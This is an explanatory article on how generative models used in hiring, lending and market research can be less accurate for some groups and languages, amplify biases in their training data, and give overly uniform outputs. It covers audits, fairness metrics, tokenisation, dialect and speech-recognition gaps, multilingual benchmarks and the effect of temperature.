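# Bias amplification, unequal performance across groups and uniform outputs in generative models used for decisions about people

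## What are the three problems, and where do generative models judge people?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or other content after training on very large amounts of it. The best known are large language models (LLMs), the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies first used them for writing and summarising. Some now also use them, or are considering using them, in decisions about people, such as whom to interview, whom to lend to, or what a certain kind of customer would think of a new product. Researchers have found three linked problems with this use. A model can be less accurate for some groups than for others, it can exaggerate the bias in the data it learned from, and its answers can be more uniform than the people they describe.

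A woman who qualified as an accountant in Nigeria applies for a job as a payroll manager in Leeds, and a language model processes her CV before any recruiter sees it. The internet holds far less text about Nigerian accounting qualifications than about British ones, so the model may treat hers as more junior than it is. If it makes this kind of error more often for Nigerian-trained applicants than for British-trained ones, it has a *performance disparity*, a difference in accuracy between groups, languages or dialects.

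Her sex could count against her in another way. Suppose men make up 60% of the finance managers in the model's training text, and the model picks the man 80% of the time when choosing between a man and a woman who are equally good candidates. Its outputs then link men with the job more strongly than the training text does, which is called *bias amplification*. A model that picked the man 60% of the time would reproduce the bias without amplifying it, but she would still be at a disadvantage.

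Uniform outputs could hurt her too. When the recruiter asks for a summary of her CV, the model may describe her in the same stock phrases as every other accountant from overseas and leave out the payroll system she built from scratch. If she applies to ten firms that all use the same model, it may make the same mistake about her ten times, whereas ten recruiters would probably have made different ones. Both are cases of *output homogeneity*, in which outputs vary less than the people or answers they represent, within one model or across several.

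The practice of treating these three problems together comes from the Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST, the US standards institute, published the profile in July 2024 for voluntary use. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", covers the amplification of historical and social biases, performance disparities between subgroups or languages, and undesired uniformity. NIST groups these because it says bias and uniformity reinforce each other. Overly uniform outputs can amplify a bias, and a skew in a foundation model (a large general model on which other firms build their products) can carry over into those products. Foundation models may therefore act as "bottlenecks", or single points of failure. In a footnote, NIST applies the idea to employment and lending, using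 the term *algorithmic monoculture* for the case where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm and their failures are correlated. NIST does not measure the reinforcement it asserts, so the claim is best taken as a hypothesis.

NIST also points out that calling a disparity a harm requires a baseline. If human recruiters misjudge Nigerian qualifications even more often than the model does, the applicant may still be better off with the model despite its disparity. NIST sees a clearer case of harm when people trust a model to work equally well for everyone, and the groups it serves badly end up worse off than they would be without it.

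### From training text to a decision

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, they feed it an enormous body of text and have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from what came before. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens a little more probable. The result is a *base model*. The glossary in the European Banking Authority's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026) similarly defines an LLM as a neural network that answers questions, writes and summarises by predicting words. Because a base model's outputs approximate the statistics of its training text, they reproduce what that text implies about who holds which job, as well as its grammar.

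The second stage is *post-training*. Developers show the model example answers, then reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. This turns a program that continues text into one that follows instructions. Neither stage normally includes an employer's own records, such as those showing who turned out to be a good payroll manager at the firm in Leeds.

To get a decision, the firm writes a prompt that contains the job description, the CV and an instruction. What comes back can take several forms:

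- **A yes or no.** The model computes a probability for each possible next token, "yes" and "no" among them. The software either takes the likelier one or draws at random in proportion, and in the latter case a borderline CV can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday.
- **A score.** Someone then has to choose a cut-off, and two nearly identical CVs on either side of it meet opposite fates.
- **A ranking.** An applicant's place depends on who else is in the pile, and can depend on the order in which the CVs appear in the prompt.
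- **A summary.** The recruiter decides, but on the basis of whatever the summary contains.
- **A simulated person.** A market researcher has the model answer as, say, a retired farmer would. This *synthetic respondent* decides nothing about any individual, yet a company may set a price or drop a product on the strength of its answers.

### Two tests, and three meanings of "fair"

The simplest way to look for unequal treatment is a *paired audit*, in which researchers submit applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the results. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the classic experiment with names, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious CVs that were randomly given White-sounding or African-American-sounding names. CVs with White-sounding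 names received 50% more callbacks. A better CV also raised the chance of a callback more for White-sounding names than for African-American-sounding ones.

Paired audits, which submit the same CV under different names, have become common in research on LLMs because a model can process a CV thousands of times under hundreds of names at almost no cost, whereas an employer would notice the same CV arriving under two names. Like audits of employers, these audits hold everything but the name constant. Real applicants from different groups also differ in the schools they went to, the breaks they took from work and the words they use to describe themselves, and a paired audit cannot show how a model treats those differences.

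The second test compares outcomes using the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a screener passes 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. Under guidelines from 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

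Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, accordingly ask for two things before they find adverse impact: a ratio below 0.8 and a z-statistic of at least 1.96. The statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups taken together. With 100 men and 100 women, rates of 60% and 45% give a z of about 2.1, and the screener fails. With 20 of each, the same rates give about 0.95, which could easily be chance.

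A screening tool can pass the four-fifths rule when all applications are pooled but fail it when jobs are examined separately, as Bommasani and colleagues found for the vendor pymetrics, whose tools are not generative. The ratio of selection rates can also obscure large differences in rejection rates when most people pass. Selection rates of 98% and 80% give a ratio of 0.82, above the rule's 0.8 threshold, although the second group is rejected at ten times the rate of the first.

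These tests reflect different ideas of fairness: equal treatment of identical applications, equal selection rates, and equal accuracy. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a screener that never receives names will pass a paired audit on names. But if it marks down gaps in employment, which are more common in women's careers, it may still select 60% of men and 45% of women. The employment gap then works as a *proxy*, a seemingly neutral feature that carries information about a protected trait.

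Equal selection rates can in turn hide unequal accuracy. Imagine two groups of 100 applicants, each with 50 people who could do the job well, and a screener that selects 50 from each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 | 50 |
| Good applicants selected | 45 | 30 |
| Good applicants turned away | 5 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 60% |

The impact ratio is exactly 1, but the screener is barely better than a coin toss for group B. Conversely, a screener that never made a mistake would fail the four-fifths rule if 60% of one group and 45% of the other could do the job. People who accept that result and people who object to it usually disagree about why the groups differ and whether the measure of "could do the job" is fair.

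No version of these three standards detects uniformity. A screener could satisfy all of them and still reject the same person at every employer that uses it. A researcher has to track the same applicants across employers to find that out.

### How widely firms use them

Most software that scores people today predates language models. A conventional credit model learns from records of past borrowers, labelled by whether they repaid, and turns a fixed list of inputs into a number. A language model takes free text and draws on patterns from a vast general corpus that the user did not choose. This makes bias amplification in the strict sense harder to establish, because it requires comparing the outputs with the training data, and NIST notes that most developers do not disclose their specific sources.

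Surveys often don't separate the two kinds of tool. In hiring, SHRM, the US-based association of HR professionals, found in December 2025 that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI of any type somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting (*The State of AI in HR 2026*). Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR. Common uses were routine tasks such as extracting data from CVs and scheduling interviews. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since a recruiter may not think of a filter in the applicant-tracking software as AI.

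For finance, the best recent figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 71% were at least piloting generative AI and 75% classical machine learning. Some form of AI was used for credit risk and underwriting by 54%, and for marketing and personalised engagement by 64%. Both of these figures combine generative and older tools, and the marketing figure does not distinguish firms that draft advertisements with a language model from firms that question simulated customers. Firms volunteered and reported on themselves, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented.

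Earlier and narrower sources are consistent with these findings. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that foundation models made up 17% of all AI use cases among UK financial firms. The Cambridge figure is a share of firms rather than uses, so the two cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. The EBA's *Special topic* on AI lists customer support and the profiling of clients and transactions for commercial purposes as the most common uses among EU banks.

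Credit decisions appear to be an exception to banks' use of generative AI. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) brought together 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. None used generative AI for it, and they gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that the banks' scoring models were mainly built on decision trees, but warn against generalising from so small a sample. A bank can therefore belong to the 71% and still score its borrowers without generative AI.

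The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also found that OpenAI supplied models to 76% of the financial firms and Google to 57%. This gives some support to NIST's concern about bottlenecks, although firms that share a supplier may use different models, prompts and cut-offs. About two-thirds of the firms did not monitor their AI for bias or arbitrary discrimination.

How much these problems affect an applicant depends on whether the software makes the decision or advises a person who does. In a survey by Avature, which sells recruiting software, only 8% of HR leaders trusted AI to make hiring decisions without human oversight. Banks told the ECB that they use AI to support human decisions on credit, except for some small retail loans, which they automate.

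In practice, the boundary between recommending and deciding is often unclear, and the lawsuit against the software vendor Workday depends partly on where it lies. When thousands apply for one job, a recruiter is unlikely to look at anyone the software does not recommend, and Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection. When there are fewer applicants, people do overrule the software. Earlier research they cite found that applicants from the bottom half of an algorithm's ranking were on the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. Banks also mean different things by a "human in the loop". At some of the banks the ECB spoke to, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

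## Why do models work worse for some groups and languages?

Models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples from some groups and languages than from others. In early 2025, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, was 43.37% English, 4.64% Spanish, 0.20% Hindi and 0.0009% Yoruba, according to *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025). That is about 48,000 times as much English as Yoruba. Dialects can be scarce too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts African American English at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because the filters developers use to clean their data remove a disproportionate amount of it.

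### The arithmetic of training

Training lowers a model's average error, and a small group hardly affects the average. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average as a weighted sum, which for two groups is

average error = γ_A × error_A + γ_B × error_B

where γ_A and γ_B are the groups' shares of the population. Training minimises the same kind of sum, with shares of the training data as the weights. If group A supplies 95% of the examples and group B 5%, a one-point improvement for A lowers the average by 0.95 points, while a one-point improvement for B lowers it by 0.05. An adjustment that helped A by one point and hurt B by ten would still lower the average, by 0.45 points, so training would favour it.

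Often there is no such conflict, because a large model has room to improve for both groups. What holds B back is then its number of examples. Error falls steeply with the first examples and more slowly with later ones, and a rare group is still on the steep part of this learning curve. Rolf and colleagues describe the curve for a group g as

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The constants σ_g and τ_g set how much these two counts matter, p and q set how fast the error falls as they grow, and δ_g is the error that remains however much data is added.

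Suppose the two groups are equally hard to learn, with σ² = τ² = 1, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, and that 10,000 examples split 95/5:

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 9,500 | 500 |
| Error | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Error after 1,000 more examples from the same group | 6.9% | 8.5% |

The extra examples help the small group about twenty times as much as the large one. Average error also falls further if they come from the small group, by 0.14 points instead of 0.09. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that when two groups are equally hard to learn, the mix of data with the lowest average error includes more of the smaller group than its share of the population. So even a developer who cared only about average accuracy would have reason to oversample minorities.

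Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, using image classifiers and simpler statistical models, not language models. With pictures of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on the number of its own examples. With book reviews, online-course records and census data, the total number of examples mattered more, so a small group benefited from the large group's data. The fitted values were unstable, and the researchers caution against reading much into any one of them. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that results for some groups, such as men and women in the medical dataset MIMIC, did not improve as their share of the training data rose, so a shortage of examples cannot be what limits those results.

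More data also doesn't help when a model applies one rule to everyone and the rule suits only the majority. For example, a hiring model might use the number of employers an applicant has had in the past five years. For permanent staff, a high number may mean that they will soon leave again, while for contractors it may just mean that they are in demand. Suppose each extra employer lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points for permanent staff, who make up 95% of the data, and raises it by 10 points for contractors. A single straight-line rule would deduct about 9 points per employer from everyone, provided the number of employers varies equally in both groups. Doubling the data in the same proportions would not change the rule.

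A more flexible model can learn a separate rule for contractors if the CV reveals who is one, but it must learn that rule from the contractors' examples alone. Rolf and colleagues found that small groups could fare worse when the model received group membership as an input, probably for this reason. Borrowers with sparse credit records and English learners whose essays are marked by software may have the same problem.

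### Tokens and their cost

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, using a vocabulary that the developer compiled from the training text. *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that sequences common in the training text become single tokens, while rare ones are split into many short pieces, down to individual bytes in scripts that the vocabulary barely covers. An employer who buys access to the model cannot change how it splits text.

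Researchers compare languages by the *tokenisation premium*, the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English equivalent. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds an average premium of 19 across 997 translated sentences for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu also have high premiums for languages with so many speakers, possibly because many of those speakers write in English online.

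The premium depends heavily on the tokeniser. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokeniser, but about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which anyone can download. A CV that takes 1,500 tokens in English would take about 2,300 in Bengali with GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 6,750 with the other two. Providers usually charge by the token, so the price rises in proportion. An unfamiliar script explains only part of the premium. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, yet it had the highest premium of all the languages tested with GPT-4o's tokeniser.

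Extra tokens also use up the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. At a premium of 4.5, a recruiter asking a model to rank CVs in a single prompt could include fewer than a quarter as many. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) reached this limit in *OmnilingualGAIA2* while testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as email and a calendar. They gave the downloadable models a window of 131,000 tokens, and some of these models ran out of space in up to 20% of their attempts in Chinese, 34% in Japanese and 44% in Hindi. The researchers reran those attempts with a larger window.

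It is less clear that splitting words into more pieces makes the answers worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy for 10 models and 16 African languages. More tokens per word generally went with lower accuracy, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the regressions. Tokens per word accounted for up to 52% of the variation in accuracy in some cases and very little in others. Languages that need more tokens also tend to have little training text, so this scarcity may explain some of the apparent effect of tokenisation.

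### Post-training and dialect

Post-training can add to the disadvantage, because developers' example answers and preference ratings are mostly in English, usually standard English. Many developers also use reward models, which are programs trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* summarises research which found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English, and that their accuracy on it was 4% lower on average.

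Hofmann and colleagues published the best-known experiment on dialect in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and say what they think of the speakers. Instead of recordings, they used tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they prompted language models to describe the writer. The models described writers of African American English more negatively and matched them with less prestigious jobs.

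When the prompts did mention race, the same models produced comparatively positive stereotypes of African Americans. *Dialect vs Demographics* notes that this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then recent models trained with human feedback. Post-training appears to have suppressed open prejudice in these models without removing the associations with dialect. An audit of a hiring tool that compares applications differing only in the applicant's name could therefore miss the dialect bias.

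Those models are now old, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found the effect again, using the same set of tweets and a finer rating scale. Models showed more bias when they rated the two versions of a tweet side by side than when they rated each one on its own. If that carries over to hiring, a tool that ranks applicants against one another in a single prompt may be more biased than one that scores them separately.

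Tweets are a poor stand-in for job applications, though. Few people write a CV in dialect, and dialect speakers may switch to standard English when they apply. Dialect is more likely to appear in a chat with a screening bot or in a recorded interview.

### Speech recognition in interviews

In a recorded interview, software may turn the applicant's speech into text before anyone assesses the answers, and any mistakes in the transcript affect the assessment. The usual measure of these mistakes is the *word error rate*, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number spoken. At a rate of 10%, the transcript of a 1,500-word interview contains 150 errors.

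Differences that large have occurred in practice. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), an overview of the field, cites a study in which the error rate of commercial systems, now several years old, was nearly twice as high for speakers of African American English as for white speakers. The overview also reports higher error rates for regional and non-native accents, and for children and older adults, which it attributes to a lack of such voices in the training recordings. People who stammer, or whose speech is slurred after a stroke, probably face the same problem, since their voices are also rare in ordinary recordings.

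The evidence on sex is mixed. Some of the studies in the overview found more errors for women, but *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found far more errors for men in a dataset called Fair-speech. It also reports that some combinations of traits in that dataset have too few speakers for a reliable comparison. The most accurate system an employer can buy may not be the fairest. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025) ranked speech models by accuracy and by fairness, and the rankings were mostly similar, but in one comparison a slight gain in accuracy was outweighed by a loss of fairness.

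Transcription errors can also lower people's opinion of a speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports an experiment in which viewers rated speakers and what they said lower when the subtitles contained errors. The speaker's accent did not change the size of the effect, but the researchers had produced the American accent by laying an AI-generated voice over a recording of an Indian-accented speaker, which may have weakened the test. They cite earlier work in which transcription software for video interviews made more errors with non-standard accents, so applicants with such accents may get lower ratings because of the software's mistakes. The raters were people watching talks, so the result may not hold for a language model scoring a transcript.

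### Have newer and larger models closed the gap?

A common reply to all this is that the gaps disappear as models improve. On exam-style questions in written language, they largely have. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, in its November 2026 version, gives results on Global-MMLU, which puts a well-known multiple-choice test of academic knowledge into 42 languages. The scores below are percentages of each model's own score in English, from Anthropic's most capable public model to its smallest:

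| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Multilingual support* had listed Yoruba scores of 52.7% to 80.3% for earlier models, using a different translation of the test. The two sets are not strictly comparable, but a change of translation is unlikely to explain so large an improvement. The remaining gap is mostly in the small models, which are cheaper, so a firm with thousands of CVs to process has a reason to choose one. Anthropic also ran the tests at maximum reasoning effort, which costs more than many firms would pay per CV.

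*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found similar progress across developers. The researchers tested 20 models and estimated how much of a model's success on a question in English carries over to the same question in another language. A score of 100 means all of it carries over. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a harder multiple-choice test in 29 languages, the median rose from 75 for older models to 93 for newer ones. On school mathematics problems, it rose from 90 to 97.

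These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the procedure could move newer models into the older group if they fitted its trend better. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, it moved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. When Bajpai and colleagues split the models strictly by date, the MMLU-ProX-Lite median still rose clearly, from 73 to 88. They acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from test questions leaking into the training data.

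Progress has been slower on factual recall. Bajpai and colleagues tested this with ECLeKTic, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Claude Opus 4.7 answered about 55% of them correctly in the language of the article and 45% in other languages. Success carried over much less well between languages with different scripts (62) than between languages that share a script (79). Bajpai and colleagues say that progress has stalled, although their split by date shows a rise from 65 to 75.

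This is probably the most relevant of the three tests for recruitment. The meaning of a foreign job title or degree grade is often a local fact, and much of the writing about it may be in the local language. A model with web search could look it up, as Bajpai and colleagues point out, but a screening tool may not have web search.

Agents show wider gaps, even in languages with plenty of training text. In tests by Caciolai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.7% of tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in ten other languages, including German, French and Hindi. The weakest of the seven models, a version of Qwen 3.6, fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. These figures count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. An employer would normally run a screening task only once, and on single attempts the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 points instead of 9. Most of the additional failures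 in other languages came from taking the wrong number of actions or writing a poor final reply. Errors with quantities and categories were no more common than in English.

Increasing model size alone did not narrow the gap in points between English and other languages. In four models of the Qwen 3.5 family, the gap was 8.1 points for the smallest and 12.7 for the largest. Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap does not close with scale, but a gap in points can be misleading when all the scores are rising. By their figures, the smallest model scored about 55% as high in the other languages as in English, and the largest about 60%. Bajpai and colleagues describe a clearer example of this problem in Google's Gemma 3 family, where the smallest model had the narrowest gap on MMLU-ProX-Lite (2.7 points) because it answered only about 17% of the questions correctly even in English.

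Performance is less even across rarer languages. *M-GATE* (2026) scored translations of difficult text from 0 to 1, and Claude Fable 5 got 0.92 for Maltese, 0.70 for Guarani and 0.62 for Fijian. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only about 0.4 for Fijian, so models are improving in these languages too. Translation scores are a reasonable guide to other abilities. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) found that they closely tracked performance on a range of tasks, with a median correlation of about 0.9 for the model Phi-4.

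### The trouble with translated tests

Most of this evidence comes from tests written in English and then translated, and a bad translation can make a model seem worse in a language than it is. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined why GPT-5 solved 97.6% of a set of school mathematics problems in English but only 80.0% in French. Part of the reason was that the marking software did not recognise French number formats, in which 2.000 means two thousand. Allowing for these formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score rose by 2 points, and the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

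The German version had similar faults. In a question about how many girls were *not* in the scouts, the word "not" was missing. The corrections raised the Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the original software could not read Bengali numerals. Some real gaps remained in smaller models. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

Caciolai and colleagues checked their test for such problems by tracing failures of Claude Opus 4.7 to their causes. They attributed 55% of its 9-point gap to the model, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the automatic marking. In one task, the agent had to find calendar events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" with words that mean job titles, and the agent failed every time. The gap therefore overstates the model's own shortcomings,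 though more than half of it would remain with perfect translations.

Translated tests can also hide a gap, because English speakers decided what was worth asking. A model can do well on an American exam in Yoruba and still misjudge a Nigerian degree. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 recent multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of the material, counted by dataset and language, was translated. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), the correlation between benchmark scores and local people's judgements was 0.68 for locally adapted tests and 0.47 for translated ones. Comprehensive tests that do not rely on machine translation exist for fewer than 30 languages, according to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*.

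## When does a model exaggerate the bias in its data?

A model sometimes exaggerates a bias in its data, even though training rewards it for matching that data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained image-recognition software on photographs of everyday activities. Women made up about 66% of the people cooking in those photographs, but 84% in the software's labels for new photographs.

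Software can exaggerate the bias in its data even when each of its guesses is the most accurate one available. Suppose 66 of 100 photographs of people cooking show women, and half the photographs are too unclear to show the cook's sex. In the clear half, the software correctly labels 33 women and 17 men. In the unclear half, it always guesses "woman", which is right about two times in three. It therefore labels 83 of the 100 cooks as women, when only 66 are.

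### Measuring amplification

Zhao and colleagues' measure starts with a bias score, the share of an activity's pictures that show a particular group:

b(activity, group) = pictures of the activity showing that group / pictures of the activity showing any group

Bias amplification can be measured by taking the group with more than an equal share of each activity (more than 50% when there are two groups) and subtracting its share in the training data from its share in the predictions. The average increase was 5.0 percentage points for 212 activities in one dataset and 3.6 points for 66 kinds of object in another. The increases were larger where one sex made up over 70% of the training pictures, averaging 7.2 and 8.1 points. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so the average is a poor guide to any particular activity.

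In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found that this measure can show a decrease in bias when bias has increased. The second dataset has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its pictures of ovens, so the 2017 measure counts ovens as linked with men, even though men make up a smaller share of those pictures than of the whole dataset. When the software linked ovens even more closely with women, the measure showed a 10-point fall in bias. Wang and Russakovsky instead count a group and an outcome as linked only if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

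Their measure also separates two directions of influence:

- from group to outcome: P(predicted outcome | group) − P(outcome | group)
- from outcome to group: P(predicted group | outcome) − P(group | outcome)

The measure averages these differences over all pairs of groups and outcomes, reversing the sign where the link in the data is negative. The example of keyboards shows why the direction of the error matters. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the data and 83% in the predictions. The error was that the software too often labelled the person a man when there was a keyboard in the picture. In pictures of men, it detected keyboards less often than it should have.

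The two errors need different remedies. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) gives the example of image-captioning software. If the software tends to report a knife whenever it detects a woman, it needs more training pictures of women with other objects, but if it tends to report a woman whenever it detects a knife, it needs more of men with knives. In recruitment, the first kind of error would be rejecting an engineer because she is a woman, and the second would be using "he" when summarising an engineer's CV that doesn't mention sex. An employer can largely avoid the second by telling the model to leave sex out of its summaries.

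A badly chosen cut-off can also produce amplification. In the dataset of objects, the software labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the two figures matched, and amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction that Zhao and colleagues designed to reduce amplification only lowered it to 0.021.

These measures count labels, so they are a poor fit for free text such as a CV summary. Nair and colleagues point out that "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" contain the same man and the same object, despite their opposite meanings. They instead hide the gendered words in a set of captions and train a second program to guess the person's sex from the remaining words. Broadly, if the program guesses more accurately from captions written by a model than from captions written by people, the model has added bias.

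### Amplified compared with what?

Whether a model amplifies bias depends on the baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT, an early language model, fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, then compared the same outputs with three baselines. Bias amplification was 0.137 compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", and 0.037 compared with English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data. Compared with US employment statistics, it was −0.125, so on average the model was less biased than the American labour market.

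A bias amplification score of zero doesn't make a model fair. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. They found almost no amplification, but the tool wrongly classed people as high risk at very different rates in two racial groups. A credit model could have the same problem if it accurately reproduced lending decisions shaped by past discrimination.

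Broad claims about amplification often mix comparisons against different baselines. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), a commentary, argues that bias in language models is typically stronger than in both the training data and the people who produced it. Some of its evidence does compare models with people, such as Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiment, in which the models' stereotypes were more negative than those people now openly express. But it also cites a study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) notes that this study compared the images with real-world statistics, which cannot show whether the model amplified its training data or copied it. The commentary adds that many biases are growing with each generation of models, although in hiring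 tests some newer models favour women. Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from AI.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, allows a proper comparison, because its developers trained it on a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" to generate pictures of people in 62 occupations. They compared these with the training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation, using

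amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average for all occupations and prompts was 12.57.

Seshadri and colleagues then showed that much of this came from differences between the training captions and the prompts. People who write captions tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics contained a gendered word, against 30% for male mechanics, while the researchers' prompts contained no gendered words. Among the engineers whose captions had no gendered words, 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images. The subjects also differed. The training captions that mentioned a "president"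 covered company presidents and a basketball executive, while the generated images mostly showed heads of state.

The closer the match between captions and prompts, the less amplification remained:

| Comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gendered words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts, without gendered words | 4.35 |
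| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

Even the last figure was significantly above zero, and it rose to 2.05 for captions without gendered words. So even after accounting for the objection, the model itself amplifies bias somewhat, but far less than it appeared to in the first comparison.

The objection makes little difference to people who use the model. They don't write prompts that look like captions, as Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone who asks for an engineer will still get a man nine times out of ten. The objection matters more to developers, who could reduce the problem by rewriting captions to resemble real prompts. Language models may show the same effect, since writers probably specify "female engineer" more often than "male engineer". The effect may be weaker in hiring, because most CVs include a name that indicates the applicant's sex.

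### Choosing the likeliest answer

A model can also amplify a bias that it has learned accurately, because of the way the software turns its probabilities into an answer. For language models, a setting called *temperature* controls this step. The software raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

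Suppose a model has to choose between a man and a woman who are equally good candidates, and gives the man a probability of 60%. At a temperature of 1 it picks him 60% of the time. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the two probabilities become 0.36 and 0.16, and his share is 0.36/0.52, or 69%. At zero the software always takes the likelier option, so the man wins every time. The table shows how often the model picks the man, for three different starting probabilities:

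| Temperature | 51% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Employers have a good reason to set a low temperature, since it makes the model more likely to give the same CV the same answer each time. But it also turns a slight preference into a consistent one. Temperatures above 1 weaken the preference (at 2, the 60% becomes 55%), but they also make the answers more erratic.

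Temperature matters most in close decisions. If the man is clearly the better candidate in 60 of 100 pairs and the woman in the other 40, the model will give the better candidate a probability near 1 each time, and it will pick about 60 men at any temperature up to 1. If all 100 pairs are close and the model gives the man a slightly higher probability in each, it will pick the man every time at a temperature of zero. Post-training can similarly sharpen a model's probabilities before anyone sets a temperature.

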